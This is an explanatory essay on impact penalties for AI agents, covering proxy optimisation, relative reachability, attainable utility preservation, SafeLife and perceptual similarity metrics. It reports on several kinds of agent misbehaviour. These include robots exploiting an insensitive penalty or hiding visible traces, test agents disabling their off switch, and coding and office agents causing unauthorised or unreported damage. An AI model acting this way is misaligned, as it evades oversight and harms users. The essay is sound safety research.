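Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a positive correlation in a reference set doesn't establish that maximising the proxy will also maximise the target, so designers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face. In a road traffic example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), average speed was a reasonable proxy because higher speeds went with shorter commutes, but a policy optimised for the proxy did worse on the true reward than typical human driving.

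Very high agreement between a proxy and people's values doesn't rule out the problem either. Cross and colleagues considered an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible combinations of settings. A proxy can match people's values exactly for three of the combinations and still give its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. For continuous worlds, they proved that however small the permitted rate of disagreement, some proxy stays within it and still leads to the worst possible outcome under enough optimisation. They constructed such a proxy by adding a narrow spike of value at the state people like least. This proves only that such proxies exist, and they called the construction unnatural. They expect most natural proxies with strong agreement to be well aligned.

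How badly a proxy fails also depends on its rare, extreme errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which hard selection on a proxy stays useful as long as extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) found that when extremes are rare in both the goal and the error, statistical dependence between them doesn't change the kind of outcome. A test on ordinary pictures contains few extreme cases, so it can't show which of these situations applies to an encoder.

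### When the exploitation fails

In the fan and heater example, the robot turns the heater's dial only because doing so earns reward. If the heater did nothing to dry the floor, the reward would be u alone, turning the dial would only add to the penalty, and the best plan would be u = 0.05 and v = 0. The encoder would be as insensitive as before, but the robot would gain nothing from it. If each unit of v earns r, the robot turns the dial by 200r/λ, so with λ = 10 even a reward of 0.1 per unit leads to a change of 2. Much of the damage possible in a household probably earns a robot nothing. Accidents can still happen, because a penalty that barely changes when the dial moves also gives the robot little reason to avoid bumping into it.

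The robot may also be unable to change v without changing something else. Suppose the heater glows as it warms up, and the glow has full weight in the embedding. If each unit of v adds 0.1 units of glow, the penalty gains a term of 0.01λv², and with λ = 10 the robot turns the dial by 4 instead of 20. If each unit of v adds a full unit of glow, the robot turns it by just under 0.05. This supports the first view, since real damage often leaves visible traces, such as shards on the floor. But if the robot can easily hide the glow by turning the heater to face the wall, the optimal turn moves back towards 20.

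Limiting the robot's search also helps. Suppose the robot starts from u = v = 0 and improves its plan gradually, changing each variable at a rate equal to the gain in score per unit of change. With λ = 10, the fan reaches 95% of its best value when the dial has moved 0.15. The dial takes 400 times as long to reach 95% of its optimum. A robot that stops early therefore gets most of the fan's benefit while causing less than 1% of the dial's eventual change.

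In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a related result they call Goldilocks' Law. In their model, a highly capable agent with a flawed goal causes catastrophe, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. Between these extremes, under a mild condition, a suitably constrained agent pursuing certain proxy goals does better than the best policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences.

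Neth suggested stopping optimisation when things begin to get worse, but he noted that people may not notice in time, especially if the effects are delayed. The distance gives no warning either if it misses the change. Designers can instead use a penalty to keep an agent close to a trusted policy, an approach that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on. According to the analysis in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), however, such a penalty bounds the size of a change in policy but not its direction. How far real planners get in practice is an empirical question.

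A minimum weight would give the strongest protection. If the dial had a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the robot would turn it by 0.2 at λ = 10, only four times as far as it moves the fan. Holding the dial to 0.05 would then take λ = 40, and the fan would still move by 0.0125. If every change that people care about, alone or in combination, has a weight of at least w, then

$$\text{true squared change} \le \frac{\text{measured squared distance}}{w^2}$$

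This holds for every plan, however hard the robot searches and however much reward the changes bring. The encoder can still ignore a flicker of the light, because the minimum applies only to changes that matter. But the minimum, like the error bound for distance-impact penalties, has to hold in every state the robot can reach.

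## The case that visible change is the wrong quantity

A minimum weight in the encoder can only protect things whose changes reach the encoder's input. People who hold the third view argue that many changes never do, so even a perfect model of human perception would give the wrong distance to penalise. Suppose the robot rinses a paintbrush in a drinking glass and puts the glass back on the shelf with a trace of solvent in it. A person comparing pictures from before and after would see no difference, and a perfect perceptual metric would give a distance of zero, but someone who drank from the glass could be poisoned. If the robot drew the curtain, half the picture would change, but nobody would mind.

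Many consequential changes on a computer are invisible in this way. Deleting a file, for example, may alter nothing on the screen. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing their access to files. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Where users' awareness was known, most noticed the harm at once, but 10% realised only later and 8% remained unaware. Of the cases where the chance of recovery was known, 40% were unrecoverable. These figures probably understate how often damage goes unseen, since people rarely report what they haven't noticed.

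### Changes that people overlook

People also miss large changes in plain view, a failure psychologists call change blindness. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, tested it with 48 colour pictures of real-world scenes. They made an altered copy of each, in which one object changed colour, moved or disappeared. The original appeared twice, then the copy twice, and so on. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds, with a blank grey field for 80 milliseconds in between. This continued until the observer pressed a key or a minute had passed. To rule out guessing, observers had to describe the change.

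Five other people had described each scene beforehand. Objects that at least three of them mentioned counted as of central interest, and objects that none mentioned counted as marginal. Ten observers took part in each experiment. They took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to a central object and 10.9 seconds for a marginal one, even though the marginal changes covered over 20% more area. Some changes took more than 50 seconds to find. When Rensink and colleagues removed the blanks, the average fell to 0.9 seconds, with no significant difference between central and marginal objects.

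Their explanation is that a change normally produces a small motion signal that draws attention to it, and the blanks drown out this signal. Viewers found the change much faster when given one or two words naming the altered part, so the changes weren't too faint to see.

How different two pictures look therefore depends on whether anything interrupts the view between them. A metric fitted to people who see the pictures with an interruption could give a moved railing a small distance, while one fitted to people who see them without a break could give it a large one. Someone who comes home hours after the robot has finished is closer to the interrupted case, but may not know that anything has changed. The observers knew that something was changing, and they nearly always identified it correctly in the end. A metric that perfectly predicted the homeowner's reactions would miss any damage the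 homeowner overlooked.

### Measuring what can still happen

The main alternative is to measure what remains possible after an action. Krakovna argued on AXRP that side effects matter because people may later want to do other things in the same place, such as putting flowers in a vase for a dinner party. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, breaking the vase wouldn't matter.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, turns this into a number. The reachability of state y from state x is

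$$\rho(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where π is a way of acting, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ_r = 1, a state that it can certainly reach has a reachability of 1, however long the journey. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline b:

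$$d_{RR}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose the robot can stand in five places and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes ten states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all ten. Once it is broken, the robot can reach only the five with a broken vase, so with γ_r = 1 the penalty is 5/10 = 0.5. The detour incurs no penalty. Drawing the curtain incurs none either, because the robot can open it again. If the robot could mend the vase in 20 steps and γ_r were 0.99, each of the five states with a whole vase would be about 18% less reachable, and the penalty would be about 0.09.

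Relative reachability averages over all states, so its penalty grows with the damage. A simpler measure that considers only whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the side and can still move it later. Neither path lets the agent restore the starting state, because it ends up on the far side of the box. The agent took the shortest path under the simpler measure and the longer one under relative reachability.

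The growth slows quickly, though. In a room with several vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, the second another quarter, and the sixth only about 1.6%. Exact calculation is also impractical outside grid worlds, because it requires computing reachability between every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states instead.

### Attainable utility preservation

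Unlike relative reachability, attainable utility preservation (AUP) is based on goals rather than states. Alexander Turner proposed it in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He defined impact as a change in how well an agent could achieve goals, and argued that it isn't a matter of object identities, particle positions or any list of variables. Painting some cars pink has a low impact by this definition, but filling the universe with pink cars has a high impact because little else would be possible afterwards.

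Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used the formula

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here R is the reward for the task, and i runs over a set of auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent keeps track of how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals but never pursues them.

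Suppose the robot has three such goals: putting flowers in the vase, lining up toys on the windowsill and standing by the door. If it does nothing, it can achieve 8, 6 and 5 on them. A step that breaks the vase and takes the robot slightly nearer the door changes these values to 0, 6 and 5.1, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 8.1/19, or about 0.43. A step that only brings the robot equally near the door has a penalty of 0.1/19, or about 0.005. If the first step instead cracks the vase so that it leaks, and the value for flowers drops to 2, the penalty is 6.1/19, or about 0.32, even if the crack occupies only a few pixels.

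Turner and colleagues pointed out that the numerator is a distance in an embedding. Each component of the embedding is the best achievable value for one goal, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. AUP therefore still compares two vectors, as in the general formula for an impact penalty, but the vectors describe how well each goal could be achieved instead of how things look.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In the grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, each goal gave every state a random value between 0 and 1, and five goals were enough. The ten-state room suggests why so few can work. For a random goal, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the vase is intact in the best state, in which case breaking the vase puts that state out of reach. The chance that the best states for all five goals can still be reached after the vase is broken is therefore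 1 in 32.

Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues were thinking of an agent that people are about to switch off. Avoiding shutdown improves the agent's prospects on almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding it. When Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and attainable utility with an inaction baseline, agents disabled their off switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. However, AUP also discourages useful improvements.

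The original form of AUP covered every computable goal, and Turner proved that any action that changes how well the agent can do on its own goal also changes how well it can do on some other goal. An encoder offers no such guarantee, because an action can help the agent achieve its goal without changing the embedding. But AUP's guarantee depends on including every computable goal, which no practical version does.

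### The SafeLife experiment

Learning how well an agent can achieve completely random goals is infeasible in a world with billions of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) replaced these goals with a single goal from a learned encoder and tested this approach in SafeLife. The reward in SafeLife doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns of cells that the agent can destroy while doing its task.

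The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder was then trained on the resulting views to compress each one into a single number and reconstruct the view from that number. It was given no information about what mattered in the views. The number became the auxiliary reward. For the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation. The agent then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

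The side-effect score was the distance between where the green cells were at the end of an episode and where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern adds roughly 4 to the score. Turner and colleagues compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. They also tried a simple penalty on the number of cells that differed from the start state. They averaged results over five random seeds for each set of eight worlds, and most tasks had four sets.

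| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Start-state penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher | Both low on side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

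AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks and increased reward on two. But penalizing simple distance from the start state prevented more damage than AUP did on two of the three tasks in which nothing appeared at random. Its weakness there was that it penalized every crate the agent moved, including crates the agent could easily move back. On the remaining task, some of AUP's advantage may come from its stepwise inaction baseline rather than from what it measures, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

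AUP still depended on an encoder. If the encoder represented flowers but not vases, AUP could penalise breaking the vase, because the robot could no longer arrange flowers in it. That is an advantage over comparing two embeddings directly. But if the damage cannot affect anything the encoder represents, now or later, the penalty is zero at any λ. The second network must also detect the damage to predict that it will lower the achievable reward.

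The quality of the encoder mattered. When Turner and colleagues replaced it with a random projection of a shrunken image, AUP still removed 48% of PPO's side effects on the task with random new cells, but had little effect on the other tasks. They also varied the number of training worlds. With eight worlds, AUP had a side-effect score of 2.19, against 4.25 for PPO, and earned nearly the same reward. When every episode took place in a new world, AUP's side-effect score was 3.93, against 5.04 for PPO, and its reward fell to 26.1, against PPO's 32.1. They suspected that the encoder's single-number output couldn't represent so many worlds. An encoder that output 16 numbers raised the reward to 32.0 but left the side-effect score at 3.95.

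Adding more auxiliary rewards didn't help, contrary to what the theory would suggest. With four, the side-effect score rose to 3.77 and the agent's reward dropped to 9.6. With eight, the agent earned almost no reward. Turner and colleagues also warned that effects far from an agent may not change its auxiliary values at all.

### One room in several representations

Turner wanted an impact measure to give roughly the same result however an agent represents the world, as long as the agent's actions have the same effects. He later stopped endorsing the list of criteria that included this requirement, but learned distances can fail it, and that is a real weakness. In the fan and heater example, multiplying the dial's component of the embedding by 20 makes the dial's contribution to the squared distance 400 times as large without adding or removing any information. Two encoders that preserve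 the same facts can therefore produce distances that rank the same two changes in opposite orders.

AUP meets the requirement if the designer fixes the goals independently of the representation. Suppose a function f gives every state a new name, and each goal assigns the renamed state the same reward as before. The achievable values then stay the same:

$$Q_i'(f(s), a) = Q_i(s, a)$$

How well the robot can arrange flowers doesn't depend on whether its memory stores the room as pixels or as a list of objects. The SafeLife version doesn't meet the requirement, because its goal comes from the encoder. Replacing the encoder with a random projection changed the results.

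Relative reachability has a similar problem, because adding detail to the robot's model can shrink the penalty for the same damage. Suppose the model distinguishes 99 arrangements of shards instead of treating a broken vase as a single condition. The room now has 500 states, of which only five contain a whole vase. If the robot can push the shards from any arrangement into any other, breaking the vase makes only those five states unreachable, and the penalty falls from 0.5 to 5/500, or 0.01. Random goals have the same problem. The chance that at least one of five random goals has its best state among those with a whole vase is about 5%.

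### The objection from human values

A designer could restore the original penalty by merging all the arrangements of shards into one state or by giving whole vases more weight. Either choice relies on knowing that people care about vases and not about where the shards land. Krakovna said on AXRP that a useful impact measure probably can't be independent of human values.

In an example by Stuart Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the bucket held ordinary water, people probably won't care, but they might if the water was special in some way. In both cases the original water has mixed with the pool and can't be recovered. The robot can refill the bucket from a tap, but that restores the earlier state only if people regard the new water as equivalent.

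Turner wanted a measure without human values in it because designers need impact penalties mainly in case an AI learns the wrong values, and a penalty that relies on learned values could fail at the same time. Krakovna thought preferences could enter the measure through the representation or through the weights on different options. She wasn't certain this would be easier than learning human values in general.

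Another difficulty is that AUP and related methods preserve the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. If a robot locks a cupboard and keeps the key, its own options barely change, but the people in the house lose access to what's inside. Turner considered measuring what humanity could achieve, but found that too complicated and used the agent's abilities as a stand-in. Some harms, such as pain with no lasting effects, also leave everyone's options intact.

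### Better sensors and judgements of harm

Defenders of learned distances can reply that an encoder could take inputs other than photographs, such as a chemical sensor's reading of the glass or a list of every file on the computer. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes recent work arguing that an agent's interface to a tool should contain information about the tool's effects.

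Zhong and colleagues tested a similar idea by building a file system that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes seemed to the agent to serve its goal. Even when agents could see what they had changed, they still had to judge which changes people wanted.

A complete record doesn't settle that question, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates. It tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program extracted every successful change from the agent's actions and compared it with a list of permitted changes that had to be specified separately for each task. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. One request was to forward an email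 from Alice, but she had sent two with the same subject, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. Forwarding the wrong email may change the mailbox as much as forwarding the right one, so the size of the change can't distinguish them.

The other reply is to train the distance on human judgements of harm. A metric that people could prompt to compare two rooms by damage instead of colour would be one version. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning from human feedback how much weight each state should get in relative reachability. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes work by Saisubramanian and colleagues that learns a penalty for harmful side effects from feedback. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the amount of change with an estimated rate of harm:

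$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta\, HR(X_t; a, a')$$

where Y is the outcome of action a, β is the weight of the penalty, and HR is the harm rate in situation X compared with a reference action a′. The reference action has a similar role to the baseline in an impact penalty.

Raters judging harm would need to know what had changed. If they only saw the room before and after, with a pause in between, they might miss the same changes that observers missed in the change-blindness experiment. A list of the altered objects would probably help them, as the cue words helped those observers. But even a careful rater would mark the contaminated glass as harmless unless the list included the solvent.

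Some information about harm may be available without ratings. *Small agents should know what their tools do* also mentions earlier work in which a network learned from the order of observations whether actions are reversible. In recordings of a household, a whole vase never appears after its shards, while open and closed curtains appear in either order. A distance based on this pattern could give more weight to breaking a vase than to moving a curtain. But it would also give weight to burning a candle or eating an apple, which are just as irreversible, though nobody would call them damage.

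## How well the distances agree with people on ordinary images

The case for learned distances depends on encoders already responding to roughly the same differences between ordinary pictures as people do. Most experiments on perceptual metrics test only whether a distance ranks changes in the same order as people do. A 2026 study also tested how large the changes looked, but the main experiments don't measure whether people think a change matters.

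### From pixel differences to DreamSim

On BAPPS, the collection of small distorted patches, Zhang and colleagues found that pixel distance agreed with people about 63% of the time. SSIM, a 2004 formula that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, did no better. LPIPS agreed 69 to 70% of the time, and a single person agreed with the others about 74% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so pixel distance got just over half of the way from guessing to a person's score, and LPIPS got about four fifths of the way.

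BAPPS tests whether a distance ranks images as people do, mostly using distortions that leave a picture's content unchanged. Fu and colleagues tuned DreamSim on human judgments from NIGHTS, where the images differ in content.

Wang and colleagues later ran both metrics on both collections. On NIGHTS, LPIPS agreed with people in 76.4% of cases and DreamSim in 96.2%. On BAPPS they were nearly equal, at 68.4% and 68.3%. Tuning on whole scenes therefore greatly improved agreement about scene content but did not improve it for distorted patches.

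The 96% looks better than it is because DreamSim was trained on the same kind of triplets it was tested on, and Fu and colleagues had removed every case on which people disagreed. The training matters less than one might expect, since Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a general embedding model which Wang and colleagues did not tune, scored 87.9% on NIGHTS. However, the training data for some models of this type includes NIGHTS. This is good evidence for the first view, at least where the difference between two pictures is clear enough for everyone to give the same answer.

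### Similar in what respect?

To collect judgments by named aspect, Wang and colleagues generated 24,342 sets of three pictures in which the odd one out depends on the aspect being compared. In one example of their method, one dog is lying down while the other two sit, another dog is under an overcast sky, and the last has autumn trees behind it. Five people picked the odd one out for each named aspect, or answered that they couldn't tell, and also picked the odd one out overall. The collection contains about 1.04 million votes on 257,391 combinations of pictures and aspects.

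Wang and colleagues used these votes to train TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity), a vision-language model that takes two pictures and the name of an aspect and returns a similarity score. They built a second test from the outputs of 17 image-processing programs, such as photo editors and programs that build a 3D model from one photograph. In this test, people saw a reference picture and two outputs, and chose the output closer to the reference in a named aspect.

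The table gives agreement with people in per cent. The bottom row is the chance that two people give the same answer.

| | BAPPS | NIGHTS | Odd one out, overall | Odd one out, all aspects | Closer output, named aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 |
| LPIPS | 68.4 | 76.4 | 53.9 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| DreamSim | 68.3 | 96.2 | 65.1 | 50.5 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | – | 55.5 | 73.7 |
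| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | – | 58.4 | 70.7 |
| TPIPS | 67.3 | 94.0 | 66.5 | 64.1 | 77.9 |
| Two people | – | – | – | 67.5 | about 89 |

When people judged the pictures overall, DreamSim came within two points of TPIPS. Across all aspects it fell to 50.5%, because it gives the same answer whichever aspect people have in mind. The general multimodal models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were told the aspect and rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, but they fell well short of TPIPS. They did better when they saw all the pictures at once, with Gemini reaching 62.0% on the odd-one-out test and GPT-5.4 reaching 77.9% on the other. Both models now have successors, which may do better. A version of TPIPS that needs more compute, in which the two pictures interact inside the network, scored 64.7% and 79.3% on the same two tests.

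The last column averages over very different tasks. When programs reconstructed a scene from a new viewpoint, LPIPS and DreamSim both agreed with people about 97% of the time. When programs edited a photograph, LPIPS scored 62.2%, DreamSim 63.7% and TPIPS, which needs more computation, 72.5%. Editing is the closest of these tasks to what a robot does, since it changes part of a scene and should leave the rest alone. The editing scores are low partly because Wang and colleagues dropped edits for which people preferred the same output on every aspect, so no metric that ignores the aspect could have been right every time.

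All these tests concern ranking, but one of Wang and colleagues' examples suggests what an overall distance would respond to in a room. In a synthetic video, a camera circles a teacup, and sunlight appears partway through. Overall similarity to the first frame mostly follows the camera angle and the sunlight. When the prompt is about the number of spoons instead, similarity drops as the spoon disappears behind the cup. An impact penalty based on overall similarity would mainly respond to the camera angle and the sunlight. One based on the number of spoons would avoid that, but it would raise a false alarm here, because the spoon is still on the table.

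Naming aspects also brings back part of the problem that impact penalties were meant to solve, because the designer again has to list spoons, vases and sockets separately. The aspects aren't fully separate either. When asked about the number of objects, TPIPS rated a pair of ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things.

In its simplest form, LPIPS keeps a pretrained encoder fixed and learns only the weights from human ratings. These weights can only amplify or suppress differences that the encoder's features already separate. Wang and colleagues tried this approach with a vision-language encoder, letting the weights depend on the aspect. Agreement on the odd-one-out test rose from 44.0% with the unweighted encoder to 45.6%, and reached 63.8% when they trained the encoder as well.

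### How much has changed?

An impact penalty needs to measure how large a change is, and so does a photo editor's slider that should change the picture equally with every step. In *UniSlider*, Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) built such a slider, using DreamSim to measure change. They noted that people who supply training data for perceptual metrics say which picture is closer, "never by how much". This doesn't guarantee that a doubled distance looks twice as large, so they tested whether it does.

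They took 15 scenes and applied one edit to each, such as turning it into winter, at four strengths from subtle to very strong. Fifteen people saw the original and two edited versions and said which edit had changed the picture more. They gave 538 judgments, or about six for each pair of strengths. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues then converted the choices into a scale for each scene with the Bradley–Terry model:

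$$P(i \text{ looks larger than } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Here θ is the perceived size of an edit. If 73% of people say that edit i changed the picture more than edit j, θ is 1 higher for i than for j. If 88% say so, it is 2 higher.

The correlation between this scale and the distance from the original was 0.862 for DreamSim, 0.859 for TPIPS, 0.808 for CLIP, 0.740 for pixel distance and 0.513 for a comparison of colour histograms. These are linear correlations. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the edits, were almost the same (0.855 for DreamSim and 0.827 for LPIPS), so metrics that ordered the edits well also gave distances roughly in proportion to the scale.

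This is the most direct evidence that a learned distance can measure amounts, and it is better than the metrics' training would suggest. In a separate study of the finished slider, 25 observers compared seven slider methods in 881 pairings and judged that UniSlider spread the change more evenly in about 83% of its comparisons.

The test was easy in some respects. Each scene had a single kind of edit at increasing strength, and even pixel distance did fairly well. A correlation of 0.862 also leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. The distance in the fan and heater example had a correlation of 0.71 with the true change, although it barely registered the dial.

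The human scale also has limits. When everyone agrees that one edit is larger than another, their choices can't show whether it is twice as large or fifty times as large. And because each scene has a separate scale, the study doesn't show whether a distance of 0.2 in a snowy street looks as large to people as 0.2 in a kitchen. A robot that works in both places would receive the same penalty for both changes.

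Serrano-Lozano and colleagues also described a failure when the instruction was to inflate a deflated ball. The ball was still flat in an early frame, but DreamSim registered the expected amount of change because a white patch on the ball had turned red.

### Pictures altered in six ways

For *SCOOTER* (2025), Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues asked 346 people to judge photographs that six programs had altered to make an image classifier misidentify them. Three of the programs changed the colours, and three redrew the picture with a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators. The programs did not target any perceptual metric, so for testing a metric the pictures are just an unusual set of alterations.

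Each participant saw 50 real and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, and rated each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Average ratings across the experiments ranged from 0.59 to 1.03 for real pictures and from −0.52 to −1.69 for altered ones, so people noticed all six kinds of alteration.

Fazlija and colleagues then computed 15 full-reference metrics, including LPIPS and SSIM but not DreamSim. These metrics compare an altered picture with its original. None agreed consistently with people's ratings across all six kinds of alteration. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for a program that shifts the colours of the whole picture and 0.27 for one of the diffusion programs. It was at most 0.14 for the other four, and slightly negative for one of them, a recolouring program.

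Some of this weakness comes from the ratings. The 61 people who judged the most conspicuous recolouring gave 3,050 ratings for 1,839 pictures, fewer than two per picture, so one person's rating can move a picture far up or down the ranking. Noise can't explain all of the weakness, because pictures from AdvPP, the program whose changes people noticed least, received about ten ratings each, and the best metric still had a correlation of only 0.10.

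Another reason for the mismatch is that the metrics compared each altered picture with its original, while the participants never saw the two side by side. One of the diffusion programs produced effectively new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. The distance should then be large, but a person who sees only the new picture can judge only whether it seems natural. SCOOTER therefore tests whether metrics rank alterations by how noticeable they are to someone without the original. A homeowner who comes back after the robot has finished is in a similar position. The test provides weaker evidence about how large a change would look with both pictures in view, and no evidence about whether the change matters.

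### Training encoders on human similarity

DreamSim learned from small variations of a scene, while other researchers have trained encoders on how people group things in general. The best-known attempt, by Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), transfers the hierarchical structure of human judgments to encoders across levels of abstraction, according to Vera's *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026). Such a hierarchy might place a Dalmatian close to another Dalmatian, farther from a poodle, and farther still from a truck.

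This kind of training teaches an encoder to rank similarities, mainly between different kinds of objects. But a household robot mostly changes the position or condition of objects that stay in the room. An encoder could learn perfectly that a vase resembles a jug more than a chair without learning how large the distance between a cracked vase and a whole one should be.

Encoders without this training already agree somewhat with people. Vera compared eight of them with human similarity data, and all but one had rank correlations between 0.39 and 0.70 on two datasets. An untrained network with random weights reached 0.11. Vera also cites a study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which found that agreement depends more on an encoder's training data and objective than on its size or architecture.

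A newer benchmark looks less favourable. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, collected 2,875 judgments from 115 people, who saw two pairs of items and chose which pair's items were closer in meaning. The items were words, pictures or a mixture. On comparisons between pictures, four versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, a related model, agreed with people in only 58.5 to 63.5% of cases.

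The format used by Li and colleagues is useful because the two pairs have no picture in common, whereas both distances in a two-alternative test start from the same reference. A penalty with a single λ also has to compare a change in one room with a change in another, so this format is closer to its task. But the test contained only 100 comparisons between pictures, so each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. People also hardly agreed with each other. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they gave the same answer 53% of the time, across all types of item. A metric can't do much better than that if people share no judgment for it to predict, so these low scores are weak evidence against the encoders.

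*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) found that some text embeddings of photograph descriptions matched people's similarity judgments better than any of the vision features it tested. The study used data from people who had arranged 100 ordinary photographs so that similar ones lay close together. It compared these arrangements with the features of six vision models, including versions of CLIP and DINO, and with the text embeddings. Other models wrote the descriptions, and language models that had never been trained on images embedded them.

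The best descriptions were only about 30 words long. A description that short might mention a vase on a shelf, but probably not a hairline crack in it or the position of a dial on the wall. A representation can therefore discard almost every detail that a robot might damage and still agree unusually well with people about which photographs are alike.

### Why ranking accuracy sets no threshold

Besides comparing plans, a designer may want a simple safety rule that rejects any plan that moves the room further than some fixed distance from the baseline. This works only if all harmless changes fall below the threshold and all damaging ones above it. Agreement on rankings doesn't show that such a threshold exists, or where it would be.

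The way TPIPS was trained illustrates why. Wang and colleagues used a formula from the earlier study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which predicts how likely people are to pick picture 1 as the odd one out of three:

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{s_{23}/\tau}}{e^{s_{23}/\tau} + e^{s_{13}/\tau} + e^{s_{12}/\tau}}$$

where s₂₃ is the similarity between pictures 2 and 3, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the prediction. Suppose the three similarities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 for a set of kitchen pictures, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for a set of garden pictures. With τ = 0.1, the predictions are about 84%, 11% and 4% in both cases, because only the differences between the similarities count. Training would treat both sets as equally good.

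If distance is one minus similarity, the closest pair is 0.1 apart in the kitchen and 0.4 apart in the garden. A threshold of 0.25 would accept the kitchen change and reject the garden change, although people's choices gave no reason to treat them differently. The formula always gives identical pictures a distance of zero, but it doesn't determine how quickly the distance should grow from there in each kind of scene.

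Serrano-Lozano and colleagues faced a similar problem because the DreamSim distance between an original and its finished edit varied more than tenfold from one edit to another. They therefore set the threshold for deciding when two frames were too alike to show separately at 3% of each edit's total distance, instead of a fixed number. A robot has no finished edit to compare with, so its designer couldn't use the same solution.

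Even if distances were comparable across scenes, a metric with a high ranking score would still make many errors at any threshold. Suppose a randomly chosen damaging change has a larger distance than a randomly chosen harmless one 96% of the time, which would match DreamSim's score on NIGHTS. Suppose also that the distances in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. The centres of the two curves are then about 2.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that accepts 95% of harmless changes also accepts about 20% of damaging ones. If the designer lowers the threshold until it accepts only 1% of damaging changes, it rejects about 44% of harmless ones, and the robot can do little of its work.

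How different a picture can be before people reject it also depends on the context. Vera reanalysed experiments in which 520 adults learned an invented word from one or three example pictures and then chose which of 24 other pictures it applied to. Within the category that the examples came from, people were less likely to choose pictures that lay further from the examples, as measured by any of the eight trained encoders. But after three examples of a narrow kind, such as Dalmatians, people applied the word to only 1.1% of the pictures that shared just the broad category, such as other animals, compared with 77.5% after three examples from across the broad category.

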